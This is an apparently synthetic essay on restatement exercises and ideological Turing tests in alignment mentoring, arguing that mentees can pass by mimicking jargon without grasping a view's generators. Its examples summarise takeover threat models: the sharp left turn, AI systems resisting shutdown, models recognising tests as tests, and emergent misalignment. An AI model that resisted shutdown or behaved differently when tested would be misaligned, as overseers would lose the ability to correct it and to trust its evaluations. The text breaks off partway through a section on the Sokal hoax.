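# Passing Restatement Exercises by Jargon Mimicry Instead of Understanding

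## Restatement exercises and what a pass is supposed to show

In a restatement exercise, someone states a view they do not hold and a grader judges how well they did it. The grader may be a mentor, a peer, a language model or an adherent (someone who holds the view). Philosophers have long recommended such exercises as preparation for criticizing a view. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend, use them to check that two people who disagree are disagreeing about the same thing. A mentor in that field may set one for a mentee, reasoning that a person who can state a rival school's view well has understood it.

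A mentee can pass a restatement exercise without understanding the view. Suppose a mentor asks a mentee to restate the view that advanced AI, built by present methods, will almost certainly escape human control. The mentee writes a fluent page that uses "convergent instrumental subgoals" and "alien ontologies" correctly and reaches the right grim conclusion, and the mentor praises it. A week later, researchers find, inside a large model, a representation of electrons that closely matches the physicist's concept. The mentee cannot say whether this should reassure someone who holds the view, because they took the words and the conclusion from its published texts without learning its generators, the assumptions and intuitions from which an adherent would work out an answer. Jargon mimicry means reproducing a view's vocabulary and known conclusions in this way, without the generators behind them.

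### Who judges, and by what standard

Three different exercises are called restatement, and people who recommend one often have another in mind. The most courteous is a rule that the philosopher Daniel Dennett credits to the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints Dennett's version, which has four steps. A critic must first re-express the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, mentions anything learned from the target, and only then may offer any rebuttal. The target, who knows the critic is an opponent, decides whether the restatement is acceptable. Part of Dennett's case for the rule is that it makes the opponent more receptive. That is a good reason to follow it, but it concerns persuasion,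 and a target may thank a critic for a restatement that is more flattering than informative. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, remarks that writers in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow the rule, and that doing so may often not be worthwhile.

Steelmanning means stating and answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if its holder never put it that way. In *In favor of steelmanning*, Addison (2023) says the steelmanner judges which version is strongest, and gives an example. A friend tells a sad person to get a dog because dogs are joyful. The sad person doesn't much like dogs and is unconvinced, but notices the friend's passing remark that the dog lies beside them and makes the house feel less empty, and concludes that they should get a cat. This is successful thinking but a hopeless account of what the friend believes,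 which Addison admits, comparing a steelman to fan fiction. Because the steelmanner is the judge, a steelman has no outside grader unless somebody adds one.

In the ideological Turing test (ITT), a person writes a statement of a view they oppose, and adherents of that view judge it without knowing who wrote it. The writer passes if the judges cannot tell them from a fellow adherent. The name adapts that of Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a judge converses with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

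### Caplan's proposal

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ITT in a June 2011 post on Econlib. Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can give a coherent account of what conservatives think, but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, thought this was false of trained social scientists and proposed a test. He would join a chat room with five liberals who hold doctorates in social science, and liberal readers would question them all for an hour, then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He also asked for fair comparisons, with intellectuals compared to other intellectuals and people compared to others in their field.

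The design has no pass mark. With six people in the room, even a flawless impostor would draw about 17 per cent of the votes, because voters would be guessing at random. Caplan wanted to bet on a comparison between two impostors. Most later talk of "passing" leaves out this comparison, along with the five genuine adherents whose answers voters can compare with the impostor's.

Caplan called the ability to pass the test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He described it as the ability to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents do, but the vote would not quite measure that. A restatement could be more persuasive than any adherent's and still lose because it sounds wrong to adherents, while one as muddled as the average adherent's could win. Caplan cared about this ability because he agreed with John Stuart Mill that a person who knows only their own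 side of a case knows little of that. He argued that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if being able to explain it nearly always leads to agreement. A false pass makes this inference unreliable, because a mimic who passes and still rejects the view looks like an informed dissenter, and their dissent is counted as evidence against a view they have never examined.

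Calling a pass a symptom is a modest claim. *Ideological Turing Tests*, Multicore's reference page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, goes further and describes passing as a sign of understanding the opposing ideology "on a deep level". Both claims infer something good about a person from a pass. Krugman's complaint instead inferred a lack of understanding from a failure, which is a different and weaker claim. Someone who believes it need only think that people who understand a view can generally state it, and can accept that other people can state it too.

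Readers of Caplan's post saw the gap within hours. One objected that parroting an opponent's argument is not the same as understanding it. Another commented only "Shibboleth", a word or habit of speech that marks membership of a group. The weaker claim also has exceptions. One commenter, a former socialist, thought he could still articulate the socialist arguments but would have trouble making them persuasive now that he no longer believed them. A restatement that gets an adherent's beliefs wrong does show misunderstanding, but one that merely sounds half-hearted may show only that its author is honest.

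Some invented figures illustrate the asymmetry between passing and failing. If eight in ten people who understand a view pass, and six in ten mimics also pass, a grader who starts at even odds should be only 57 per cent confident of understanding after a pass, and 33 per cent after a failure. If only one mimic in ten passes, the grader's confidence after a pass should be 89 per cent. The value of a pass therefore depends on how often mimics pass, and Caplan's post gives no estimate of that. Others have since run such contests.

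### Which skill is the general one

Alignment researchers have argued about which of these exercises should be the norm. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, favors ITT-passing and gives steelmanning a narrower use. His best reason is that what a person believes is a question of fact. Someone who replaces the belief with a better one has changed the subject and made it harder for either party to notice the original mistake. Bensinger quotes two people whose views others had steelmanned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, says that the ITT is the tool for communication and that steelmanning suits cases where one has met only a garbled version of an idea. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants to AI safety, finds that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

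Bensinger adds a qualification that is important for mentors. His version of the ITT tests whether people can correctly describe someone's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can imitate that person's speech patterns or jargon. The voters in Caplan's test would care about imitation, because they rely heavily on speech patterns to judge. Bensinger keeps the name of Caplan's test, but his version is much closer to Rapoport's rule.

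Davis (2024) replied in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. Davis wants to model the world, and other people's models interest him mainly as a means to that. He could not pass an ITT for Islam or extrasensory perception, and he thinks this is basically fine because his time is limited. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass an ITT for his views before they speak, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his errors. He thinks anyone curious already repairs flawed criticisms and answers the repaired versions, much as a programmer corrects a colleague's suggestion while adopting it. He concedes that some people who believe they are steelmanning produce arguments worse than the originals, and he recommends the ITT as a remedy for them.

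Some commenters on Davis's essay asked how anyone can steelman an idea they do not understand. Another suggested steelmanning positions and saving the ITT for people, which seems right. Davis's argument is stronger when two researchers want to know whether a claim is true. In teaching, though, a mentor who sets a restatement has already decided that the rival view is worth the mentee's time, and wants to know what the mentee understands. A steelman is a poor test of that, because a mentee who has missed the point of a view can build a stronger argument for something else and be satisfied with it.

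### Two lineages in alignment research

The views that alignment mentees restate tend to belong to lineages, groups of researchers who share teachers, texts, vocabulary and starting assumptions. One lineage formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its adherents expect that an AI able to do original research will have acquired habits useful for almost any goal, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, well before training has given it reliable restraint. They also expect its concepts to differ from ours. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, treated this difference in concepts as the root of the view. Yudkowsky replied that it would not surprise him to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside a machine. He expects the large differences to be in concepts that depend on the thinker's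 own workings, such as "easy to understand", and he includes human values among these, so the electron result that stumped the mentee should hardly change his view.

The other lineage trains and tests present-day models. Its members try out methods of supervision, study the insides of networks and provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory to learn how to prevent it. They assume that much of what they learn will carry over to stronger systems, and that alignment can be solved through repeated trial and correction. Many of them work at AI companies or research groups such as Redwood Research. They differ widely in how worried they are, but they generally think the MIRI lineage's near-certainty of disaster is unjustified.

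In many sciences, experiments eventually settle disagreements. They seldom can in conceptual alignment research, which proceeds mainly by argument about systems nobody has built yet. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes a typical case, Karnofsky's exchange in late 2022 with one of MIRI's leading researchers. To pin down their disagreement, the two imagined a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, good enough to stand in for the best alignment researchers and trained to imitate one of them. Soares was about 85 per cent confident in the difficulty he saw, while Karnofsky thought it possible but much less likely. Neither could run the experiment, so a wrong framing on either side could go uncorrected.

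A mentee usually gets a framing of the field from a mentor. The MATS programme, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, runs much of its training in streams under particular mentors. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, scholars in one stream often receive continued mentorship afterwards and end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud* reports that Cloud went from mentee to mentor on the same team. Mentees don't always stay in their mentor's circle, since another of that team's mentees became a research lead at MIRI. Still, someone who has learned the field from one teacher has had little occasion to find out which of their assumptions are optional, and stating a rival's view is an easy way to find out.

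### What is known about the practice

The best-documented restatements in alignment come from senior researchers. After an exchange with Soares, Karnofsky summarized Soares's view and revised the summary until both were reasonably happy with it. In comments kept in the text, Soares broadly endorses the central passages but notes, "I wouldn't use the same words in quite the same ways". Karnofsky had passed Rapoport's test using his own acronym for the actions a safe AI must avoid, and he still disagreed with Soares. Rohin Shah similarly summarized a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, discussed the summary with Yudkowsky in 2021, and then published a revised version.

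Wentworth's attempt had a less clear result. He changed one belief in his own picture of AI and found that, as far as he could tell, the result looked like Yudkowsky's, though he said explicitly that he was not attempting an ITT. Wentworth was an expert who had thought about Yudkowsky's view at length, but Yudkowsky still answered that more of the disagreement probably lay elsewhere, in whether present training methods can point an AI at any intended goal. Wentworth doubted this because he shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about those methods. When Wentworth wrote a companion piece on the researcher Paul Christiano, a curator praised it and asked for someone on the other side to say whether it was accurate.

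There is less first-hand material from mentoring. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* (2022) reproduces questions from the application to work with Hebbar and Soares in an early round of MATS. Applicants could choose an alignment proposal, take two or three of Yudkowsky's arguments for doom, and say what each concretely meant for that proposal and where it might fail. Another question asked them to describe a research agenda in at most 100 words, then the properties of reality it needs in at most 100 more. These tasks demand more than a summary, though no adherent had to approve the answers. An unsigned and undated list of skills for alignment researchers, *How to make someone who has a shot at creating technical foundations*, tells readers to imagine what a doubter would say in both a steelman and an ITT version, because "these are different skills". Neither document reports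 how well people did on the exercises.

No one appears to have studied how well alignment mentees do on restatement exercises, or how well graders judge them. The closest available figures measure other things. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that scholars rated their own understanding of the major alignment agendas 1.75 points higher on a ten-point scale after the programme, but a successful mimic would report the same gain. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that programme alumni gave the next cohort's research plans a median score of 76 out of 100, but those plans described the scholars' own projects rather than restating someone else's argument. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers were impressively accurate at predicting which research directions their colleagues favour, but a person can do this without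 knowing the colleagues' reasons. Most of the evidence on imitation and on graders therefore comes from politics, religion, physics and education, and applying it to alignment mentees is an inference.

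## What it means to grasp what generates a view

People who hold a view can usually say what it implies about a case that is new to them. They work this out from the assumptions, models or intuitions that generate the view.

The word "generator" comes from Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, where *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018) describes "high-level generators of disagreement". These remain when two people understand exactly what they are arguing about, agree on what the evidence says, and still disagree for reasons they find hard to define. One of his examples is a person who cannot say how a proposed regulation would go wrong, but distrusts it because they have seen many well-intentioned regulations backfire. Alexander suspects that such generators usually start the disagreement, and that people find many of their more specific points afterwards. He uses the phrase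 only for what is left at the end of an argument, but in the wider sense a generator may also be an explicit model that its holder can write down and defend.

An invented case shows how a generator differs from the things people mistake for it. A city proposes to license dog groomers, and a resident objects. His conclusion is that the city should drop the plan, and his premise is that the licence fee will drive small groomers out of business. He also has a slogan, "red tape kills small firms", and a motive, since he owns a grooming salon. The city then removes the fee from the plan. His premise no longer applies, the slogan doesn't settle whether a free licence counts as red tape, and his motive could lead him to support or oppose the licence, because it might keep out competitors. He still objects, because he expects rules to do harm that their authors did not foresee. That expectation is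 his generator, and someone who knew it could have predicted his answer.

The line between a generator and a motive is not always clear. A reader who commented on Alexander's essay traced his distrust of the state to a childhood revulsion at arbitrary authority, and admitted that he looked for supporting data later. This revulsion sounds like a motive, but it also counts as a generator, however unscientific, because he reaches conclusions by asking whether a policy resembles the bullying he hated. Anyone who wanted to restate his politics would do better to learn what strikes him as bullying than to learn his statistics.

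### Rebuilding a belief from nothing

In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) proposed that people test whether they have the source of a belief, or only the belief, by asking whether they could regenerate the belief if it vanished from their minds. He considers this similar in spirit to a test that Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, proposed in 1976. McDermott was criticizing programs that represented happiness by linking a token named HAPPINESS to another named STATE-OF-MIND, because the English names made the programs look wiser than they were. He advised programmers to rename a key token to something like G1073 and see whether they still admired the system. Yudkowsky adds that with all the names gone, nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

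Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn*, a short reference entry, defines a sharp left turn as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains while the alignment properties it had earlier do not. A mentee can copy that sentence correctly but might be unable to explain the idea without the words "capabilities", "alignment" and "generalize".

Yudkowsky's test gets stricter the more knowledge one imagines losing. In *Truly Part of You*, he thinks he could re-prove Pythagoras's theorem if he forgot every proof of it, but he is less sure he would notice there was anything to prove if he forgot the theorem too. He also imagines a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket when a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out when a sheep returns. An apprentice who has learned the routine as magic can follow it until he accidentally drops in an extra pebble. He then doesn't know what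 to do, though anyone who knew what the pebbles were for would take one out.

Yudkowsky's test needs some adjustment before it applies to restatements, because it concerns beliefs a person holds, and a mentee restating a rival view does not hold it. The mentee need not be able to reach the view from their own evidence, but they should be able to reason from the adherents' assumptions to their conclusions. People also run the test on themselves, and a fluent mentee may feel quite certain of passing, so a grader needs something they can observe.

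### Six abilities, and the ones a written restatement misses

In 2016, the philosopher Alison Hills analysed understanding why something is so as a set of observable abilities, which she calls "cognitive control". Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes her list. On her account, if *q* is the reason why *p*, a person who understands why *p* believes both *p* and that *q* is the reason for it, and in the right circumstances can do six things. Four concern *p* and *q* themselves, and two concern *p\** and *q\**, which are similar but not identical to *p* and *q*.

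A mentee who thinks the rival view is false can still meet Hills's requirement to believe *p* if *p* is a fact about the view's adherents rather than the rival view itself. For example, *p* could be that they expect trained restraints to fail in very capable AI systems, and *q* could be the set of generators that leads them to expect it. The mentee can accept that *q* explains their expectation and still think they are wrong.

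| Ability on Hills's list | What it amounts to for a restated view | Does a written restatement test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Follow an adherent's account of the view | Only indirectly, since the writer may have skimmed for phrases |
| Explain why *p* in one's own words | Explain why adherents hold the view | Yes, if the words really are the writer's own |
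| Conclude that *p* from *q* | Get from the generators to the known conclusion | Partly, since the writer can copy the inference |
| Conclude that *p\** from *q\** | Work out what adherents would conclude if the facts were different | No |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | Find the generators behind the known conclusion | Partly, since the writer can copy these too |
| Given *p\**, supply *q\** | Explain an adherent's verdict on a new case | No |

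The untested abilities involve new cases. Morita gives the example of Alice, who lacks them. She reads in a reliable chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are polar because they are shaped like a trigonal pyramid. She has good reason to trust the book, so she knows that the shape causes the polarity. She then learns that a water molecule is bent, but cannot say whether water is polar. Morita concludes that Alice knows why ammonia is polar, in the sense of knowing the cause, but does not understand it. A jargon mimic is in Alice's position. The mimic knows from a trustworthy source what the adherents believe and the reason they give, and can report both accurately.

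Philosophers disagree about whether this separates understanding from knowledge. Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding*, argues that the abilities involved are the same kind people use in ordinary cases of knowing a fact, not a special practical skill. Morita replies that Alice does use an ability to gain her knowledge, that of judging which books to trust, but that it does not let her work out a molecule's polarity from its shape. This dispute matters less to a grader than the fact that Alice cannot answer the question about water, whatever her condition is called.

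The philosopher Xingming Hu describes a child who says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but who can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu thinks she does not even know the cause, and infers that merely knowing a cause requires being able to answer some what-if questions. Morita replies that the child lacks the concept of causation, and that anyone who has it can answer such questions automatically. So a mentor learns very little by asking what adherents would expect if their stated reason were false. A mentee who has noticed the word "because" can answer that they would no longer expect the conclusion. The question has to change the facts in a way whose consequences can't be inferred from the word "because" alone, as the question about water did for Alice.

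### Two mentees and one new finding

A claim from the MIRI lineage illustrates the difference well. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) argues that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. He expects that some system will start working well in fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and that the good behaviour its builders trained into it will fail at about the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

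Soares's main reason is that very different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compares this to a well that systems slide into if their builders push them far enough, and he sees no similar well that would pull a system's goals toward the ones its builders want. Capability also works against the restraints, since a capable system has reason to stay switched on whatever its goal is. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and gave them hunger and sexual desire as a result. When their descendants became clever enough to pursue reproduction deliberately, they instead invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

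In a constructed example, two mentees, Ana and Ben, restate Soares's claim. Ana writes that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, because there is an attractor for competence and none for good values, so trained restraints will fail when the system becomes capable enough. Ben writes nearly the same sentence, but replaces "when the system becomes capable enough" with "after the sharp left turn". An adherent accepts both restatements.

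The mentor then asks them what an adherent would say about emergent misalignment, a result from 2025. Researchers found that fine-tuning a language model, or training it further, on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations.

Ben answers that an adherent would feel vindicated because the finding confirms the view. He reasons that the model's capabilities generalized and its alignment did not, as the sharp left turn predicts.

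Ana answers that an adherent would think the finding has little bearing on the main claim, and might even be encouraged by part of it. The claim is about what happens when a system becomes much more capable and its restraints get in the way of its goals, and nothing like that happened to this model. The finding does suggest that narrow training can change a model's conduct as a whole, which would be welcome if good training could do the same. But an adherent would also notice how little bad training it took, and would still want to know what will keep the model's values in place when it becomes far more capable.

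Ben's answer uses the right vocabulary but describes the wrong event. After fine-tuning, the model's bad behaviour spread, but the model did not become competent in new fields. Someone could have used the same slogan to argue just as fluently for the opposite verdict, that a disposition learned in one narrow setting generalized very widely, so dispositions generalize well and the result counts against the view. Since the slogan fits both verdicts, Ben cannot have derived his from it. He picked the gloomy one because he knows that adherents are gloomy. Ana, by contrast, had to ask what conditions the claim requires and whether the experiment met them.

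Soares wrote his post three years before the finding, so Ana could not have copied her response to the finding from it, and we can check her reasoning against it. He lists results that he would not count against his view, such as language models answering moral questions as well as other questions. He expects systems to keep improving on measures of alignment until the turn comes, and he thinks this will create a false sense of security. He gives the example of a fictional company that trains its AI to accept being shut down in games and to refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft*, then decides that alignment was easy after all. Ana likewise discounts evidence from systems before the turn, and her worry about what will hold the values in place matches his point about the missing well. Her suggestion that the finding might be encouraging is not in the post, and adherents could reasonably differ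 about how much weight to give it, so the post supports her reasoning more than her verdict.

Ben could learn to do better without understanding any more. "That is weak evidence, because it comes from before the turn" is itself a stock reply that he could give to every experiment he hears about. Soares anticipates the complaint that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He admits that, inconveniently, people who are sceptical now are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late. But he also says that a technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model, and so might seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn.

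So the mentor in the constructed example asks about another case, in which a system makes discoveries in several sciences far from its training and still lets its operators shut it down, even when this ruins its plans. Ben says that this is weak evidence too. Ana says it should trouble an adherent, because the restraints have held under the conditions in which adherents expect them to fail. She adds that an adherent would first want to know whether the system had any real chance of resisting. Ben's stock reply doesn't work here, because he learned when adherents had used it but not why.

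### Whether a peer could have written it first

Yudkowsky (2022) proposes a far stricter standard. *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, and he claims that a peer could have written the list unprompted. He equates the ability to notice and fix the flaws in his analysis with the ability to have written the document before he published it. Apparently nobody had written it. He considers one innocent explanation, that somebody had the knowledge but could not write comprehensibly, but is "not particularly hopeful" that it is true.

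This is the most severe form of the deletion test, since the peer has to find the questions as well as the answers. A mimic cannot pass it because the text they would need to copy does not exist yet. If someone had independently produced a similar list in 2021, the list would have been excellent evidence that they understood the problem as Yudkowsky does.

Yudkowsky, however, draws his conclusion from the fact that nobody else had written such a list. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replies that others understood enough to write one but had different priorities. He opens the same post by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* similarly objected that some people, including Christiano and Soares, could have written the document but thought they had better things to do. Another reported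 learning little from it compared with what they already knew.

Christiano has the stronger argument, since people leave documents unwritten for many reasons besides lack of understanding. But his reply shows only that silence is weak evidence of inability, not that he or anyone else could have written the list. Nobody can find out now, because everyone in the field has had the chance to read it. A reader who finds nothing new in the list may have known its points all along, or may be mistaking recognition of them for the ability to come up with them.

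Even if Yudkowsky were right about his peers, his standard would be the wrong one for a restatement exercise. He wants to find people who can do new basic research on the problem, whereas a mentor wants to know whether a mentee understands someone else's view. A researcher who thinks half the items on the list are mistaken would never write it unprompted, however well they understood why its author believes them. Like Yudkowsky's standard, a question about a new case gives the mentee no answer to copy, but it does not require them to agree with the view.

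### Hard cases

Many adherents cannot state their own generators. Alexander says that high-level generators usually form out of hundreds of cases and are hard to simplify, and that sharing the situations that produced them may be the best one can do. Soares has a mild form of this problem, since he cannot specify the relevant thresholds beforehand and hopes to know them when he sees them. It would be unfair to fail a mentee for not putting into words what adherents cannot. On Hills's list, such an adherent is weak at explaining the view in their own words but strong at judging new cases, and the same may be true of a mentee who has absorbed the same intuition. The grader can then only compare the mentee's verdicts with the adherent's, and would need several dissimilar cases because a mentee can match one verdict by luck.

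Published arguments are also a poor guide to generators for a social reason. Alexander notes that talking about generators takes a lot of trust, because a hostile listener can treat an admitted intuition as an admission of bias. The commenter who described his childhood revulsion at authority likewise said that he finds it easier to cite statistics on life expectancy. Adherents therefore have a reason to publish the arguments they can defend and keep quiet about the intuitions behind their views. A mentee who faithfully restates the published argument may be restating something the adherents thought of after they already held the view.

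A view is also harder to grasp when its adherents reach the same conclusion from different generators. Soares is pessimistic about humanity's chances, and many people assume this is because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily hard as a technical problem. He calls that "flatly false" and one of his least favourite misconceptions of his views. He regards alignment as a normal scientific problem, made somewhat harder by the shortage of time, and is pessimistic because almost nobody is working on the parts he considers central. If a thousand gifted researchers took up those parts tomorrow, Soares ought to become more hopeful, while a pessimist who thinks the problem is nearly unsolvable ought to change their mind much less. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review, compares Soares's claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment with the opposite claim, and attributes the conflict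 partly to different assumptions about how much autonomy an AI has and how closely people supervise it. The review is also mostly pessimistic, but someone who reasons this way should care a great deal about whether a particular AI stays under supervision.

A view may have no single generator, because the people who hold it may have reached it by different reasoning. A mentee's restatement should make clear whose reasoning it follows. If it follows Soares's and the grader is pessimistic for different reasons, the grader may mark a correct derivation as a misunderstanding.

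Incoherent views are even harder to grasp. Suppose the man who opposed the grooming licence also wants the city to license dog trainers strictly. If he believes that rules always do unforeseen harm, he should oppose both licences. A mentee who derives the man's opinions from that belief alone will wrongly predict his view on trainers, and one who repairs the inconsistency will have written a steelman. Understanding him means knowing which consideration he will apply to which case, and perhaps that a trainer's dog once bit him. If the best predictor is something he would indignantly deny, such as self-interest, then an accurate account of what generates his views will fail any exercise he grades.

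A mentee also has to be slow to call a view incoherent, because a view looks like a set of unconnected claims to someone who has missed what generates it. In alignment research, it is often unclear whether the view is incoherent or the reader has missed something. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* wrote that many of the classic arguments are "secretly vague analogies and intuitions about evolution", and urged new researchers not to spend much time trying to internalize the post's ideas. If the critic is right, a mentee who can say where the analogy with evolution fails, and how adherents respond when challenged on it, understands the view as well as anyone can. Otherwise, the mentee probably needed to ask one more question. In both cases the mentee needs to know what the analogy contributes to the argument, which a restatement can omit even if it mentions the condom and ape examples in the right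 places.

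## How a mentee can pass on vocabulary and stock conclusions

Suppose a mentee named Carla has learned the field from a mentor in the MIRI lineage. Her mentor asks her to restate the view of the lineage that trains and tests present-day models. She has one afternoon, and the quickest method is to collect its adherents' public statements and rearrange them.

She begins with their terms, taking "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour) from a few papers and blog posts. She notes adherents' conclusions on standard questions, such as that near-certainty of disaster is unjustified, and their replies to common objections. When critics say that experiments on weak systems reveal little about strong ones, adherents answer that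 systems improve in steps and each step gives some warning about the next. She also studies their tone, which is measured and full of probabilities, and drops the grim aphorisms she picked up from her own mentor. Then she puts all of this into her own sentences.

The verdicts keep her from making an obvious mistake, the stock replies get her through a round of follow-up questions, and the paraphrase stops her mentor from recognising the sources. The tone is harder to get right, because she has to decide which adherents to sound like. Someone imitating a Christian in a religious ITT can give themselves away by showing more knowledge of theology than most Christians have.

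Carla never had to find out why adherents trust experiments. Her mentor could ask her what adherents should do if new models learned to recognise most tests as tests. The answer "keep iterating" sounds right but misses the difficulty, since trial and correction works only while people can see the errors. Adherents have written about this problem, but Carla did not come across what they wrote. She can add their answer to her notes later, but her mentor will then need a different question.

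### Learning the words without meaning to deceive

Carla may sincerely believe she has understood the view. In *Guessing the Teacher’s Password* (2007), Yudkowsky describes how this happened to him at nine. He had read popular physics books, knew that light, sound and matter were all waves, and was proud of knowing it. Years later he thought about the wave equation on and off for three days, until it seemed obvious. He then realised that he had never had any idea what physicists meant by "wave".

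Yudkowsky blames schools for part of this. In his example, a teacher asks why a metal plate beside a radiator is warmer on the side facing away from the heat. "I don't know" earns no credit, so a student tries "because of heat conduction?", a phrase the teacher has used that term. If the student had used conduction to make a prediction, they would have expected the near side to be warmer. But the student is guessing a password, and if this one fails they will try "convection". Yudkowsky thinks people do this unless someone trains them out of it.

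A restatement exercise can reward the same habit. The physics student could at least check an answer by putting a thermometer on the plate. Carla is studying what other people believe, so to check her answer she would have to predict how an adherent would respond to a new question and then ask the adherent. An exercise that ends with a written page doesn't require her to do this.

Animals can learn the wrong skill just as innocently. A dog that practises finding scented objects hidden by its owner may learn to watch for small changes in the owner's posture. When a judge hides the object at a competition, the dog finds nothing. A mentee who talks regularly with one mentor can likewise learn which phrases make the mentor nod.

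One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay defends copying, arguing that people learn a language by repeating what others say, and that a teacher who calls light by an unfamiliar word may not have finished explaining the word. Yudkowsky allows that "heat conduction" can be a useful first thought if the student goes on to ask what it means and what it predicts. Carla's vocabulary might therefore be a step toward understanding, but if her mentor passes her at that stage, she has little reason to go further.

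### Whether a view is small enough to memorise

There is an argument that Carla's method can defeat the ITT altogether:

1. An ideology's adherents ask a limited number of questions, and each has a standard answer.
2. The standard answers are public.
3. Paraphrase hides the fact that someone has copied an answer.
4. So a person can satisfy adherents without understanding what they believe.

Followers of the Austrian school of economics, for example, start from the axiom that humans act, and they say that nobody can consistently deny it because a denial is itself an action. Someone who doesn't understand this argument can still copy it from an Austrian website, make the wording more casual and type it into a chat room. Followers might even prefer this answer to one from a sincere follower who had studied the website less carefully.

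Two thought experiments in philosophy help show how much this argument assumes. In 1980 John Searle imagined sitting in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read, and he follows the rules to send back answers that could pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that he would still understand no Chinese. Many critics reply that he and the rule book together would understand it. Even if they are right, that doesn't help Carla's mentor, who wants to know what Carla understands without her notes.

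The machine Ned Block described in 1981 is a closer model of Carla than Searle's rule book is, because she also retrieves answers that other people worked out. The machine's programmers have written out every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and produces the next line. Searle's rule book could contain a great deal of reasoning about what the characters mean, but Block's machine contains none, and Block held that the only intelligence it displays is its programmers'.

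Nobody could build it, however, because if a judge could say any of a thousand sensible things at each turn, ten turns would allow 1,000<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, different sequences of remarks. The argument against the ITT works only if an ideology involves far fewer possible exchanges than ordinary conversation. That may be so if adherents keep to forty standard questions, because Carla could learn the answers in a weekend. But a questioner who may combine any of those forty with any of fifty recent experiments has 2,000 questions to choose from, and the published texts will not have answered most of them.

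Whether memory is enough depends on the exercise. For a single written page without follow-up questions, the mimic needs only one good entry in the table. Caplan proposed an hour of questioning, which gives adherents many chances to ask something the mimic hasn't prepared for. An adherent of the Austrian school might say, "I grant that denying the axiom is an action. How does that show that people act the rest of the time?" Similarly, answering "No" when asked whether you are awake proves that you are awake now, but not that you never sleep. Austrians sometimes reply that they mean only purposeful behaviour, and the questioner can then ask how any economics follows from the claim that purposeful behaviour is purposeful. A mimic who has memorised one paragraph will be struggling to answer by this point.

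Mathematics examiners alter a familiar problem just enough that a memorised solution fails. This is harder in politics or conceptual alignment, where a grader has no proof to check an answer against, so a confident mimic may get away with improvising.

The claim about paraphrase is also open to doubt. Austrian economists distinguish action from behaviour such as a reflex, so a mimic who replaces "action" with "behaviour" to disguise a copied sentence changes its meaning. To paraphrase without changing the meaning, a person has to know which words matter, which already takes some understanding. But banning paraphrase would not help, because sincere adherents also repeat their favourite texts.

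A more philosophical reply is that anyone who could answer everything an adherent might ask would understand the view, whatever their method. This is hard to dispute if "everything" includes questions nobody has thought of yet, but the mimic in the argument is prepared only for the standard ones. Some people add that if a view consists only of recitations, whoever recites them understands it as well as anyone can. That would be true if its adherents also only recited, but adherents who can work out what their view implies about a new case know something the reciter does not.

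### The Sokal hoax

The best-known case offered as proof that mimicry works is a hoax by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published his article on quantum gravity, which he had filled with nonsense. In *Throwing a spanner in the text*, Sokal says he wanted to know whether the journal would print nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors' politics. *Swallow Hard*, an essay on the affair, says his method was to give the judges their own sympathies in jargon they would recognise and to cite them as authorities. Carla followed much the same plan in her afternoon of collecting.

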